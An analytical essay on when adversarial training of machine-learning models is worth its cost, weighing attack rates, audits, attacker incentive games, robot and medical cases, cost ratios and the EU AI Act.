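Raff and colleagues call an attack unrealistic if it would work only against a negligent company, impractical if it requires so much information that no sensible attacker would go to the trouble, and solvable if other tools deal with it well enough without a robust model. That leaves evasion by an attacker with partial or no knowledge of the model as the only threat for which they think an average company might want a robust model.

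Raff and colleagues rate white-box attacks as improbable because an attacker who knows everything about a company's systems has usually broken in already and has easier ways to do harm. The survey on access partly supports this, since only 4.1% of respondents had models that outsiders could attack this way. But a product that runs on customers' computers is likely to be among those models, and Raff and colleagues themselves classify the Cylance case as white-box.

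The bigger difficulty is that "about 0" is not precise enough for the decision. Someone who sees two attacks in every 1,000 inputs might well call that "about 0" or "low", but at a cost ratio of 100 it is more than twice the rate at which the leading CIFAR-10 model breaks even with the best standard one. Raff and colleagues say the entries in the table come from judgement, and they are most useful for deciding which attacks to think about first.

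They also expect the risk to grow, because fooling the model will eventually become the easiest attack left as companies fix their ordinary security problems. They therefore advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

### What the lack of reports is worth

The short list of incidents is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a successful evasion attack looks like a normal prediction. A malware detector that has been fooled, for example, reports that the file is harmless. One practitioner interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues relied on similar evidence about poisoning, saying that his company hadn't observed much of it and so didn't worry.

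Companies are poorly equipped to notice attacks. Of the 25 organisations that gave Kumar and colleagues a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and most security engineers couldn't detect or respond to attacks on them. Two respondents had seen self-driving vehicles misread images but could not be sure whether an attacker was involved. Grosse and colleagues asked their 271 respondents to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 100, how likely they would be to notice an attack, but discarded the question because the answers clustered around 50 and were uninformative.

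Companies that notice an attack have little reason to disclose it. Two large multinationals that Bieringer and colleagues approached for interviews refused after internal risk assessments. The Cylance and Proofpoint cases are public because the people who found the weaknesses wanted to publish them. Criminals who found similar weaknesses wouldn't want to publish them.

A lack of public reports is some evidence against frequent attacks across a whole industry, but almost none against a handful of them. Suppose each successful attack on some type of model has a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none has become public is then 60% after ten attacks and 0.6% after a hundred. The 5% is invented, and the chance of no reports would be higher if companies keep quiet for the same reasons. That would weaken the evidence but not eliminate it.

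A lack of known attacks is stronger evidence that attacks are rare when the victim would learn of the model's mistakes anyway. A bank hears about a fraudulent payment when the customer complains, even if the fraud detector let it through. The bank may not know whether the fraudster designed the payment to look normal, but it knows that the model missed something. A company that screens job applications will rarely learn that an applicant stuffed a CV with the right keywords.

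### Measuring the rate by audit

A developer whose model is already running can look for attacks directly. Raff and colleagues recommend that every company check a random sample of its model's predictions against careful labels, which they note gives an upper bound on the attack rate.

The calculation is short. If a share p of all inputs are attacks, the chance that one randomly chosen input is not an attack is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them contain no attack is

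(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the auditors check 3,000 random predictions and find no attack. If the attack rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and it would be smaller at any higher rate. So the developer can say with 95% confidence that the attack rate is below about 0.1%. When an audit of n predictions finds no attack, the bound is close to 3 / n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound rises to about 0.16% if the auditors find one attack in 3,000 predictions, and to 0.21% if they find two.

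The same formula can test an assumed attack rate. If 1% of inputs were attacks, a random sample of 300 inputs would contain at least one attack about 95% of the time. A company that assumed 1% and finds no attacks in 300 should probably lower its estimate.

The audit's required size depends on the break-even rate it is meant to rule out. The table again uses the leading CIFAR-10 model and the 99.50% baseline, with an assumed five minutes to check each prediction.

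| Cost ratio | Break-even attack rate | Predictions to check, if none is an attack | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 40 | Half a day |
| 10 | 0.78% | 380 | 4 days |
| 100 | 0.08% | 3,800 | 8 weeks |
| 1,000 | 0.008% | 38,000 | A year and a half |

When a successful attack does about as much harm as an ordinary error, a few hours of checking samples can show that adversarial training isn't worthwhile. When one successful attack would be a disaster, even a very low attack rate can justify the training, and sampling can hardly rule out a rate that low. An organisation in that position has to decide from what it knows about attackers' motives and access.

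The bound assumes that auditors recognise every attack they see. If they recognise only a share s of attacks, the bound becomes 3 / (n × s). For 3,000 predictions, it rises from 0.1% to 0.2% if they spot half of the attacks, and to 1% if they spot a tenth. The company can estimate s by secretly adding its own attacks to the sample. If the auditors find 40 out of 50, s is about 80% and the bound is 0.125%. This estimate covers only the kinds of attack the company has thought of.

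Auditors have an easier job in some applications. In the app store example, suppose that staff examine 3,000 random apps that the detector has accepted. They only have to find out whether each app is malware, for example by running it, and not whether its author disguised it on purpose. If all 3,000 are harmless, at most about 0.1% of accepted apps are malware, and hardening can't prevent more misses than that. With a cost ratio of 10, hardening is then worthwhile only if it lowers clean accuracy by less than about one point.

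Attacks on image classifiers are harder to identify, because an image that an attacker has altered by a few brightness steps may look normal to the auditor, who then can't tell whether an attack caused the model's error. Since a standard model gets nearly all attacked images wrong, a cautious developer can bound the attack rate by counting every error as a possible attack. The 99.50% model makes about 15 ordinary errors in 3,000 images. Counting all of them as attacks gives a bound of about 0.77%, almost eight times as high as if auditors could tell attacks from ordinary errors.

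The sample also has to come from the whole period the estimate covers. Criminals who find a trick that works tend to use it until it stops working, so a detector may receive no attacks for months and then thousands in a week, which an audit of a single quiet day would miss.

Before launch, a detector's developer has no predictions to audit but can often use existing records to find an upper limit on the attack rate. If 0.2% of a bank's card payments are fraudulent, disguised fraud can't make up more than 0.2% of the payments the new model checks, unless the model attracts more fraudsters. This limit is much less useful for a spam filter, because so much mail is spam.

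## Would attackers leave a hardened model alone?

An audit counts the attacks on the model a company already runs. If the company replaces that model with a hardened one, more attacks will fail, and some attackers may give up or look for an easier target. The break-even rule uses one attack rate for both models, so in that case it underestimates the value of hardening.

Deterrence can add only limited value. Suppose nobody ever attacks the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, while the standard model, with 99.50% clean accuracy, gets every attacked image wrong. If all errors count equally, the hardened model is the better choice once attacks would make up 5.8% of the standard model's inputs, instead of 7.3%. The change is modest because the leading model already withstands almost three-quarters of attacks. For Mądry and colleagues' 2018 model, which withstands fewer than half, complete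 deterrence would lower the break-even rate from 21.9% to 12.4%. But attackers have less reason to leave a model alone when it fails more often.

### The spam-filter game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, with costs on both sides. The filter gives every feature of a message, such as a word, a score for how strongly it suggests spam, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than getting through is worth. The costs include lost sales, since a heavily disguised message sells less.

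Suppose a message is 4 points over the threshold, each innocent word the spammer inserts removes 1 point and costs 0.1 cents in lost sales, and reaching the inbox is worth 0.5 cents. Disguising the message takes four words and costs 0.4 cents, so the spammer does it. If the company retrains the filter so that each inserted word removes only half a point, the disguise takes eight words and costs 0.8 cents. That is more than reaching the inbox is worth, so the spammer leaves the message undisguised and the filter blocks it.

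In Dalvi and colleagues' analysis of spam filtering, hardening the filter deters the spammer by raising the cost of each disguise. The filter learns from undisguised mail, the spammer responds, and the filter then adapts to that response. They assumed that each side knows the other's costs, which they admit is unlikely in practice, though each side could make a rough guess.

### When an attack is worth trying

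Samsinger and colleagues built their game around the chance of success instead. The attacker pays a fixed cost for each attempt, earns a reward if it succeeds and pays a penalty if it fails. The penalty might be a closed account or a prosecution, or simply that the defender learns something from the failed attempt. If q is the share of attempts that succeed, an attempt earns on average

q × reward − (1 − q) × penalty − cost

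This is zero when q equals

μ = (cost per attempt + penalty) / (reward + penalty)

So μ is the success rate at which the attacker breaks even. If q is below μ, a rational attacker never attacks. If q is above μ, they attack every input they can reach. If q equals μ, they are indifferent and may attack some inputs and leave others alone.

The leading model gets 26.29% of attacked images wrong, so it deters only attackers whose μ is above 0.26. Mądry and colleagues' model gets 55.96% wrong, so it deters only those above 0.56. All four attackers would attack the standard model, which gets every attacked image wrong. The amounts in the table are invented.

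| Cost per attempt | Penalty for failure | Reward for success | μ | Attacks Mądry and colleagues' model? | Attacks the leading model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $0 | $10 | 0.001 | Yes | Yes |
| $1 | $0 | $3 | 0.33 | Yes | No |
| $1 | $40 | $100 | 0.29 | Yes | No |
| $1 | $200 | $100 | 0.67 | No | No |

Samsinger and colleagues expect most real attackers to resemble the one in the top row. Because attacks are cheap and rarely punished, μ is close to zero and any chance of success is enough to justify an attack. *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues, 2024) extends the game with 300 measurements of accuracy, robustness and computing cost. It finds that a rational attacker can benefit from cheap attacks that researchers had dismissed, such as adding a single precomputed change to every image. Cheaper attacks lower μ further.

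The game probably understates deterrence in one respect, because it treats the cost of the attacker's preparations, such as training a copy of the target model, as already spent. Someone still deciding whether to begin would count that cost. Suppose preparation costs $10,000, each attempt costs $1 and a success brings in $10. An attempt then earns $9 on average against the standard model and about $1.63 against the leader, so the attacker needs about 1,100 attempts to recover the $10,000 from the standard model and about 6,100 from the leader. Hardening could therefore drive away small operations even though each attempt would still make money, while a large criminal business would carry on.

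### When both sides mix

The defender also has payoffs in Samsinger and colleagues' game: a reward for every correct answer, a penalty for every error and a running cost for each model. The penalty is the same whether or not the input was attacked. If the two models cost the same to run, the defender wants the one with the higher overall accuracy.

Now take an attacker with a μ of 0.4. If the defender always uses the leading model, the attacker stays away. But without attacks, the defender would rather have the standard model's higher clean accuracy. If the defender switches, the attacker comes back, and the defender wants the hardened model again. Neither side can settle on one choice, so the only stable outcome is one in which both randomise. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. It requires two conditions:

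- μ is higher than the attack's success rate against the hardened model and lower than its success rate against the standard one. Here, 0.4 lies between 0.26 and 1.
- The attacker controls a larger share of the inputs than the break-even attack rate, which is 7.3% for the leader and the 99.50% baseline.

In equilibrium, the defender sends just enough inputs to the standard model to make attacking barely worthwhile. That share is

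(μ − success rate against the hardened model) / (difference between the two success rates)

which is 0.137 / 0.737, or about 19%. The attacker then succeeds in 40% of attempts, exactly the break-even point. The attacker's side is simpler. They attack just often enough to make the defender indifferent between the models, which by definition is the break-even rate of 7.3% of all inputs. If they control 20% of inputs, they attack a little over a third of those.

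Both models are then right about 92.2% of the time. The defender would do better to announce the hardened model and stick to it, because the attacker would stay away and accuracy would rise to 93.68%. The game rules this out because both sides choose at the same time. Merkle and colleagues conclude that a rational defender would hide as much as possible about the system. Secrecy may lower the attacker's chance of success, but it weakens deterrence, since an attacker who doesn't know that a model is hardened has no reason to stay away until some attempts have failed.

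Samsinger and colleagues doubt that the mixed equilibrium matters much in practice. It is very unstable, because a small change by one side leads the other to stop mixing. It also requires a fairly high μ, which they don't expect.

### Attackers who can try again

If every attempt has the same cost and the same chance of success, retrying doesn't change who attacks, because the hundredth attempt is worth making exactly when the first is. But retrying greatly increases the damage, since at least one of five independent attempts gets past the leading model about 78% of the time and past Mądry and colleagues' model about 98% of the time.

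If attackers get five tries each and need only one success, it takes about 3.4 times as many of them to make hardening with the leading model worthwhile as it would if they got one try each, whatever the cost ratio. Keeping such an attacker's chance of success below 10% would require a robust accuracy of about 98%, which is higher than the leading model's accuracy on ordinary images.

If attempts are free and failure has no consequences, μ is zero and no model with a robust accuracy below 100% deters anyone. Hardening may then raise the attack rate. Attackers who keep trying until they succeed need one attempt against the standard model and an average of 3.8 against the leader, so the hardened model would receive nearly four times as many attacks without stopping any of these attackers.

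Real attempts are not independent, and the dependence mostly helps the attacker. As Goodfellow points out, an attacker who has found one input that works can keep sending it. From then on the success rate is 100%, whatever the model's average robustness, until the defender notices. A white-box attacker can search in private and submit only images that already work. The thresholds of 0.26 and 0.56 come from white-box tests, but they describe deterrence only for an attacker who has to send an image to find out whether it works. Someone without the model's weights would normally succeed less than 26% of the time, so hardening should deter more of those attackers than the table suggests.

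Attackers can also pick inputs the model handles badly. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, tested an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 with twenty-step PGD. It classified 71.9% of attacked ships correctly, but only 21.2% of attacked cats. An attacker who can choose the picture will start from cats and succeed 78.8% of the time, so only a μ above 0.79 would keep them away. They would get through within two attempts about 96% of the time. Zhi and colleagues warn that skilled attackers can identify such weak classes, and a developer who expects them should put the robust accuracy of the weakest class into the calculation instead of the average. (An attacker who has to disguise a particular object doesn't have this choice.)

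### Accepting that every attack succeeds

In Samsinger and colleagues' game, a rational defender may keep the standard model if attackers control only a small share of the inputs, even though the defender knows they will attack every input they can.

Suppose 1% of inputs are attacked and the standard model, which has 99.50% clean accuracy, fails on all of them. It is still right on 98.5% of all inputs. The leading model is right on 93.5% if the attacks continue and 93.68% if hardening deters every attacker. Even perfect deterrence can't make up for the lost clean accuracy, because the defender would accept about 582 extra errors per 10,000 ordinary inputs to avoid at most 100 successful attacks. In the game, the attacker always attacks, the defender never defends, and neither would gain by changing strategy.

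The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same, a simplification that Samsinger and colleagues say others might dispute. With a cost ratio of 10, the break-even attack rate falls to 0.78%, so a defender facing a 1% attack rate should harden the model after all.

The game also fixes the share of inputs that attackers control. That is reasonable for a border camera, since a smuggler can't increase the number of travellers, but not for a mail filter or an app store, where anyone can submit more inputs. If word spreads that a detector never catches a certain trick, the attackers' share may rise from 1% to 10%, which is above the break-even rate even with equal costs. So a defender who keeps the standard model should expect the attack rate to rise and keep measuring it.

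### Attackers who want a particular mistake

Most adversarial training prepares a model for an attacker who benefits from any error, but few real attackers do. A seller on an online marketplace wants a product to look more expensive, not cheaper, and someone who tampers with road signs gains more by turning "stop" into "yield" than by swapping two signs that hardly affect traffic.

In *Adversaries with Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then attacked it with opponents who gain only when the model gives certain wrong answers. For each true class, a one-target opponent gains from one wrong answer, such as "truck" when the image shows a dog, and a three-target opponent gains from three.

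| Opponent | Accuracy of the adversarially trained model |
|---|---|
| None | 79.8% |
| One target, average | 69.9% |
| One target, easiest to resist | 77.3% |
| One target, hardest to resist | 59.8% |
| Three targets, average | 58.5% |
| Any error will do | 45.5% |

An attacker who needs one particular wrong answer lowers the model's accuracy by 9.9 points on average, compared with 34.3 points for an attacker who accepts any error. The attacker with one target is also easier to deter, because their attacks succeed less often. The model's error rate under these attacks is 30.1%, but some of those errors are ordinary mistakes that don't give the attacker the answer they want, so the average success rate is below 30.1%. An attacker who accepts any error succeeds 54.5% of the time.

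But the model has given up accuracy for protection that it doesn't need. The same network reaches 93.1% clean accuracy with ordinary training, 13.3 points more than with adversarial training. Ehrenberg and colleagues therefore propose strategic training, which changes only the simulated attacker, so that it pursues only the targets a real one would want. If the developer knows the targets exactly, this raises accuracy against one-target opponents by about 6 to 10 points on average.

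Usually the developer knows less than that. Ehrenberg and colleagues also tested two broad guesses about the attacker's goal, measuring accuracy against the most harmful attacker that fits each one. In the first, the attacker wants the model to give a wrong answer of the same general kind as the truth, such as one animal for another, perhaps because the error is harder to notice. In the second, the attacker wants a drastic error, such as an animal for a vehicle.

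| Training | No attack | Same-kind errors | Drastic errors | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 79.8% | 49.6% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
| Strategic, expecting same-kind errors | 78.9% | 52.5% | not reported | 40.7% |
| Strategic, expecting drastic errors | 85.1% | not reported | 73.4% | 33.4% |

If attackers want drastic errors and all errors harm the defender equally, strategic training lowers the break-even attack rate from 16.5% to 9.8%. If they want same-kind errors, the rate stays at about 21%, because accuracy under attack rises only a little and clean accuracy falls slightly. Ordinary adversarial training already focuses largely on errors like confusing a cat with a dog, because they are the easiest to cause. Strategic training against same-kind errors worked better on a set of German road signs, where it raised the same network's accuracy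 under attack from 55.4% to 64.9% and its clean accuracy from 90.9% to 92.0%.

If the defender guesses the attacker's aims wrong, the model loses some of its protection. A model trained for an opponent who seeks drastic errors gets 33.4% right against one who accepts any error, 12.1 points less than a model with ordinary adversarial training. If errors on attacked and clean inputs are equally bad, its higher clean accuracy makes up for this until attacks reach about 30% of inputs. If an error on an attacked input is ten times as bad, that limit drops to about 4%. Ehrenberg and colleagues tried to reduce the risk by training against the expected opponent most of the time and against random one-target opponents for the rest. This helped when the guess was wrong and kept some of the gain when it was right. But even a model trained only against random opponents did worse against the most harmful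 unexpected opponent than a model with ordinary adversarial training.

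## Which errors cost more, those an attacker causes or those the defence adds?

A successful attack usually costs more than an ordinary mistake, but adversarial training can add many ordinary mistakes for every attack it stops. Suppose a model handles a million inputs a year, 100 of them attacks, and adversarial training lowers its clean accuracy by one point and raises its robust accuracy by 60 points. The training then stops 60 attacks a year and adds about 10,000 ordinary errors, so it is worthwhile only if the average attack it stops would have cost at least 167 times as much as the average error it adds. The cost ratio in the break-even rule is the cost of a stopped attack divided by the cost of an added error, and the examples so far have mostly assumed that it is 1, 10 or 100.

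### Setting the cost ratio

Raff and colleagues use the example of a lender to show why errors caused by an attacker can cost more than ordinary ones. When a model approves a bad loan by mistake, the borrower may still repay it, and if not, the lender can go to court and recover the money at some expense. A fraudster may already have laundered the money or moved it to a country that won't cooperate. Raff and colleagues think the costs may differ by orders of magnitude.

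Some invented amounts show where such a ratio could come from. Suppose a typical loan is $10,000 and the lender recovers $8,000 of an ordinary bad loan after collection costs, so it loses $2,000. The lender loses the full $10,000 on a fraudulent loan, which is only five times as much. But many of the errors that hardening adds will be refusals of good applicants, each of which loses the lender perhaps $300 in profit. If nine in ten of the added errors are refusals and the tenth is an ordinary bad loan, the average added error costs $470, and the ratio is 21. Fraudsters also have no reason to ask for a typical loan. If the model can approve up to $50,000, the lender should expect them to apply for that much, and the ratio is 106.

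| What the lender compares | Cost ratio | Break-even attack rate, if hardening costs 1 point of clean accuracy and adds 60 of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A typical fraudulent loan with an ordinary bad loan | 5 | 0.33% |
| A typical fraudulent loan with the average added error | 21 | 0.08% |
| The largest fraudulent loan with the average added error | 106 | 0.016% |

The lender should count only the money that hardening would save. If a third of the fraudsters the model rejects get the same loan at a branch, stopping a $10,000 fraud saves about $6,700 on average, and the ratio falls from 21 to 14.

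Repeated attacks can easily be counted twice, once in the attack rate and again in the cost per attack. A fraudster who finds an application that works may send it 40 times before anyone notices. The lender can treat this as 40 attacks that cost $10,000 each or as one attack that costs $400,000, but combining the rate from the first with the cost from the second makes hardening look 40 times as valuable as it is. An audit counts inputs, so an attack rate from an audit should be multiplied by the cost per input.

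Ordinary errors are usually spread over many customers who each lose a little, so people tend to give them little weight, sometimes too little. But with robots, some ordinary errors have been serious, and the errors that hardening adds have come in clusters.

### Robots that worked worse after hardening

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) reports tests on a four-wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network detects hand gestures in the camera feed that switch the robot on and off, and another turns readings from a LiDAR, a laser range-finder, into movements.

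They trained the camera network against one-step attacks that could change each pixel by at most 1 or 2 brightness steps. For the LiDAR network they used a generalisation of adversarial training, which they call safety-domain training. The developer specifies whole regions of possible inputs and the acceptable answers for each, rather than small changes around each training example. In this case the robot must not drive forward when the LiDAR shows something within 20 cm ahead. The training algorithm computes an upper limit on the loss over each region and lowers that limit, which gives a guarantee that PGD can't. At level 1, the rule applies when three neighbouring beams detect the obstacle, and at level 2, one beam is enough. Level 3 also covers a wider range of surroundings.

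The robot then went through seven scenarios, such as following its operator down a narrow hallway or recognising gestures from someone in a surgical mask.

| Network and training | Accuracy on ordinary validation data | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, standard | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Camera, budget 1 | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| Camera, budget 2 | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
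| LiDAR, standard | 84.7% | 7 of 7 scenarios completed |
| LiDAR, safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| LiDAR, safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| LiDAR, safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The loss in accuracy was a poor guide to how much worse the robot behaved. With a budget of 1, the camera network lost 5.6 points and the robot behaved no worse. The LiDAR network lost 7.9 points at level 1, and the robot failed two of seven scenarios. Lechner and colleagues explain this by where the errors fall. Adversarial training scattered the camera network's errors across all the scenarios. The LiDAR network's errors at levels 1 and 2 came only when the robot was driving forward, close to the situations in which the rule forbids driving forward.

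Lechner made the same point in TechTalks' *Adversarial training reduces safety of neural networks in robots*. The article compares two networks that each make errors 5% of the time. One that makes them sporadically may hardly affect the robot, while one that makes several in a row may crash it. The size of an error matters too, since mistaking a truck for a pedestrian could be much worse than mistaking it for a car. Lechner also said the standard network had never crashed the robot, which made him question the point of adversarial training.

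Nobody attacked the robot in any of the seven scenarios, so they show how often the defence adds failures but not how many crashes it prevents. The standard LiDAR network was vulnerable to attack, as Lechner and colleagues found readings that made it choose "forward" with a large object 10 cm away. Suppose one trip in 1,000 involves such an attack, which always makes the standard robot crash and never the level 1 robot. If the level 1 robot fails two trips in seven, it is the better choice once a crash is about 286 times as bad as a failed trip. A crash could plausibly be that bad if the robot might hit a person, but it is much less plausible that anyone would tamper with one trip in 1,000.

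That justification does not apply to the camera network with a budget of 2. It classified only 32.5% of its attacked training images correctly, about the same as guessing among three gestures, so it lost 26.5 points of clean accuracy for almost no protection. It had only 1,825 training images, and adversarial training is known to do badly on small datasets.

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), most of the same team tried again with newer techniques: larger networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of small squares), smoother activation functions, different training settings, and adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. They tested 456 models on gesture recognition, LiDAR navigation and a new task, steering a car in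 a simulator.

In the driving task, each model drove 100 times in each of four conditions, and a run counted as a crash if the car left the road. Most standard models drove all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. No model adversarially trained with a large perturbation budget drove safely. Adversarial training also made the cars crash more in autumn and at night, conditions that were missing from the training data.

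Lechner and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the harm to ordinary accuracy still outweighs the improved robustness "by an order of magnitude". Their results on gestures don't fit that conclusion. The table compares three hardened networks with the best standard one on clean accuracy, measured on newly collected images, and robust accuracy at a budget of 8.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Break-even attack rate, equal costs |
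|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, standard | 94.1% | 0.8% | – |
| ResNet-50, budget 1 | 86.1% | 18.9% | 31% |
| ResNet-50, budget 4 | 68.6% | 77.0% | 25% |
| Large vision transformer, budget 8, with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% | 5.5% |

Each hardened network gained more points of robust accuracy than it lost in clean accuracy, and the last gained 17 times as many as it lost. Elsewhere in the paper, Lechner and colleagues claim more narrowly that the loss from adversarial training is ten times as large as the improvements from the newer techniques. Even that ratio seems high for the LiDAR task, where they put the loss from safety training at around ten points and a wider network recovered about two at level 2. The driving results support their verdict better, because there they counted crashes and the hardened cars did worse.

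The 5.5% is probably too low as well. The robust accuracy was measured on images similar to the training set, and the clean accuracy on new images meant to resemble real use, which would explain how a network can appear more accurate under attack than without one. The attack was also fairly simple. Still, this network is an exception to the general verdict. Lechner and colleagues expected that combining techniques might eventually close the gap.

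### Robots since 2025

Results on newer robots are much more favourable to hardening. Many of these robots run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The usual attack is a printed patch in the camera's view.

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, hardened only the part of the model that processes images. They trained it to represent an image with an adversarial patch as the original network represents the same image without the patch and, to protect ordinary performance, to represent ordinary images as before. In simulation, the average failure rate without a patch rose from 25.3% to 26.8%, and under the team's own patch it fell from 100% to 65.8%. If all failures are equally bad, hardening breaks even when about 4% of runs are attacked.

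A year later, Zhang, Yang and colleagues applied the same defence to a more capable model with two cameras and a patch in front of each (*Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, 2026).

| | Short tasks, standard | Short tasks, hardened | Long tasks, standard | Long tasks, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without a patch | 97.2% | 96.4% | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| Success with patches made for the standard model | 22.2% | 96.2% | 10.0% | 85.2% |
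| Success with patches made for the model under attack | 22.2% | 85.4% | 10.0% | 43.8% |

Even against the stronger patches, hardening prevents as many errors as it adds at an attack rate of 1.3% on the short tasks and 1.7% on the long ones. Without an attack, hardening causes four more failures in 500 runs on the short tasks and three more on the long ones, which could be chance.

The protection is narrow, however. On an older model, the same defence raised success from 0% to 60.4% against the type of patch used in training, but only to 2.8% against a patch that draws the model's attention away from the object it should pick up. The second patch comes from *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), whose own defence also trains the network to keep its attention in the right place. That defence reached about 73% success against the attention patch and 75% against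 the other, and success without a patch fell by only 0.2 points. But the same team designed the attention patch and the defence, and the comparison did not include patches optimised against the hardened model.

There is less evidence from physical robots. Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran 100 trials of each of four tasks on a real robot arm. A printed patch cut the average success rate from 68.0% to 20.3%, and hardening brought it back to 48.5%. They don't report how often the hardened arm succeeded without a patch, the kind of figure that counted against hardening in 2021. If 1% of the arm's runs were attacked and all failures were equally bad, hardening would be worthwhile only if it lowered ordinary success by less than 0.3 points. If a failure under attack were 100 times as bad as an ordinary one, hardening would be worthwhile even if it lowered ordinary success by 28 points.

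The earlier conclusion about robots no longer holds in general, at least in simulation. The newest models lose little ordinary performance, and the decision depends on whether anyone would attack the robot and with which patch.

### Where attackers do more damage

The cost ratio is clearly high in payments. If a bank's model blocks an honest payment, the customer confirms it or uses another card. If the model approves a disguised fraud, the bank or the customer may lose the whole amount. The $77 million that criminals made from invoice fraud in China covers many false approvals, so it doesn't give the cost of a single one. Adversarial training would probably not have prevented that fraud.

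Face recognition at a door perhaps has the highest ratio of the cost of a successful attack to the cost of a false rejection. An employee whom the system rejects tries again or shows a badge, which might cost the company $2 of working time. An intruder can choose the door and the hour, and might take equipment worth $20,000. At this ratio of 10,000, if adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 5 points and raises robust accuracy by 50 points, it is worthwhile when more than about one entry attempt in 100,000 is an attack.

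For malware, a missed program can encrypt a company's files, while a false alarm usually leads to a support call. But if an adversarially trained detector mistakes a common system file for malware, it may disable every customer's computer on the same day. A vendor can check for this by running both the standard and the adversarially trained models on the most widely used files before release, and should weight such an error by the number of computers it would affect.

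### Medical images

Researchers disagree about whether medicine is unusually exposed to attack. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, argued that it is, because a lot of money depends on each diagnosis and some doctors and hospitals already tailor their billing to what insurers will pay. Raff and colleagues reply that altering a medical record is easier than altering a scan, and that criminals attack hospitals mainly with ransomware, since fooling a model would take a lot of effort for little reward. The two sides are closer than they look, because Finlayson and colleagues also worried about money more than sabotage, and Raff and colleagues see an opening for attackers in hospital payroll and invoices, where fraud-detection models may be in use.

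The relative harm of the two kinds of error gives another reason to doubt that adversarial training is worthwhile. A missed tumour harms the patient equally whether an attacker or a weakness in the network caused the miss, so for misdiagnosis the ratio of harm from an attacker's error to harm from one the defence adds is about 1. The ratio may be lower for billing fraud, because paying for an unnecessary treatment can do less harm than missing a cancer. Suppose adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 2 points and raises robust accuracy by 50. It then breaks even when 3.8% of scans are attacked if the ratio is 1, or 29% if the ratio is 0.1. Few people would expect attackers to manipulate that many scans.

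The argument against adversarial training is weaker where a false result leads straight to surgery or where one person could alter thousands of scans at once. It also depends on the training reducing accuracy somewhat. If an adversarially trained network read ordinary scans as well as a standard one, there would be little reason to refuse it.

### Rare disasters

Some people reject expected cost as a criterion because it gives little weight to rare disasters. The alternative is to limit the worst loss. Suppose a warehouse operator has to choose between two models for its robots and believes there is a 1% chance each year of a serious attack.

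| | Standard model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors per year | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Additional loss if an attack comes | $20 million | $2 million |
| Expected cost per year | $400,000 | $520,000 |
| Cost in the worst year | $20.2 million | $2.5 million |

The standard model has the lower expected cost. But if the operator has $10 million in reserves and refuses any option that could lose more than that in a year, it will choose the hardened model, which costs an expected $120,000 more a year.

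The main objection to this rule is that it ignores how likely the disaster is. If the chance of an attack were one in a million, the operator would still choose the hardened model and pay $300,000 a year in extra ordinary errors to avoid an expected loss of $18. The choice also depends on which disasters the operator thinks of. Hardened cars in the simulator left the road more often in autumn and at night. If an ordinary error by the hardened robot could cause a $30 million accident that the standard robot would avoid, the worst-loss rule favours the standard model, however unlikely the accident is.

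Defenders of the rule can answer that nobody knows the chance of an attack is 1%. In this example, the hardened model has the lower expected cost if the chance exceeds 1.7%, and no audit could distinguish 1% from 1.7% before the first attack. This uncertainty is a fair reason to distrust the expected cost, but not to ignore probability altogether.

A better solution is to include the cost of bankruptcy. The $20 million loss would ruin the operator, and the owners would also lose a business that might have lasted for years. If the business is worth more than $12 million to them, the hardened model has the lower expected cost too. At a chance of one in a million, the standard model still has the lower expected cost.

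### Legal exposure

Legal costs can make both kinds of error more expensive. Raff and colleagues note that current law gives victims of adversarial attacks some recourse but doesn't settle who is liable. The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and requires their makers to state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. It also names adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake, and requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for them.

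This doesn't oblige anyone to use adversarial training. Detecting and responding to attacks also count, and the measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks. The same article also requires accuracy, so a company could breach it either by ignoring attacks or by hardening a model until it fails too many ordinary people. A written calculation of the attack rate, the two accuracies and the cost ratio would help the company defend its decision, whether or not it uses adversarial training. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

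Some of the cases with the highest cost ratios fall outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out financial fraud detection and face recognition that only confirms a person's claimed identity.

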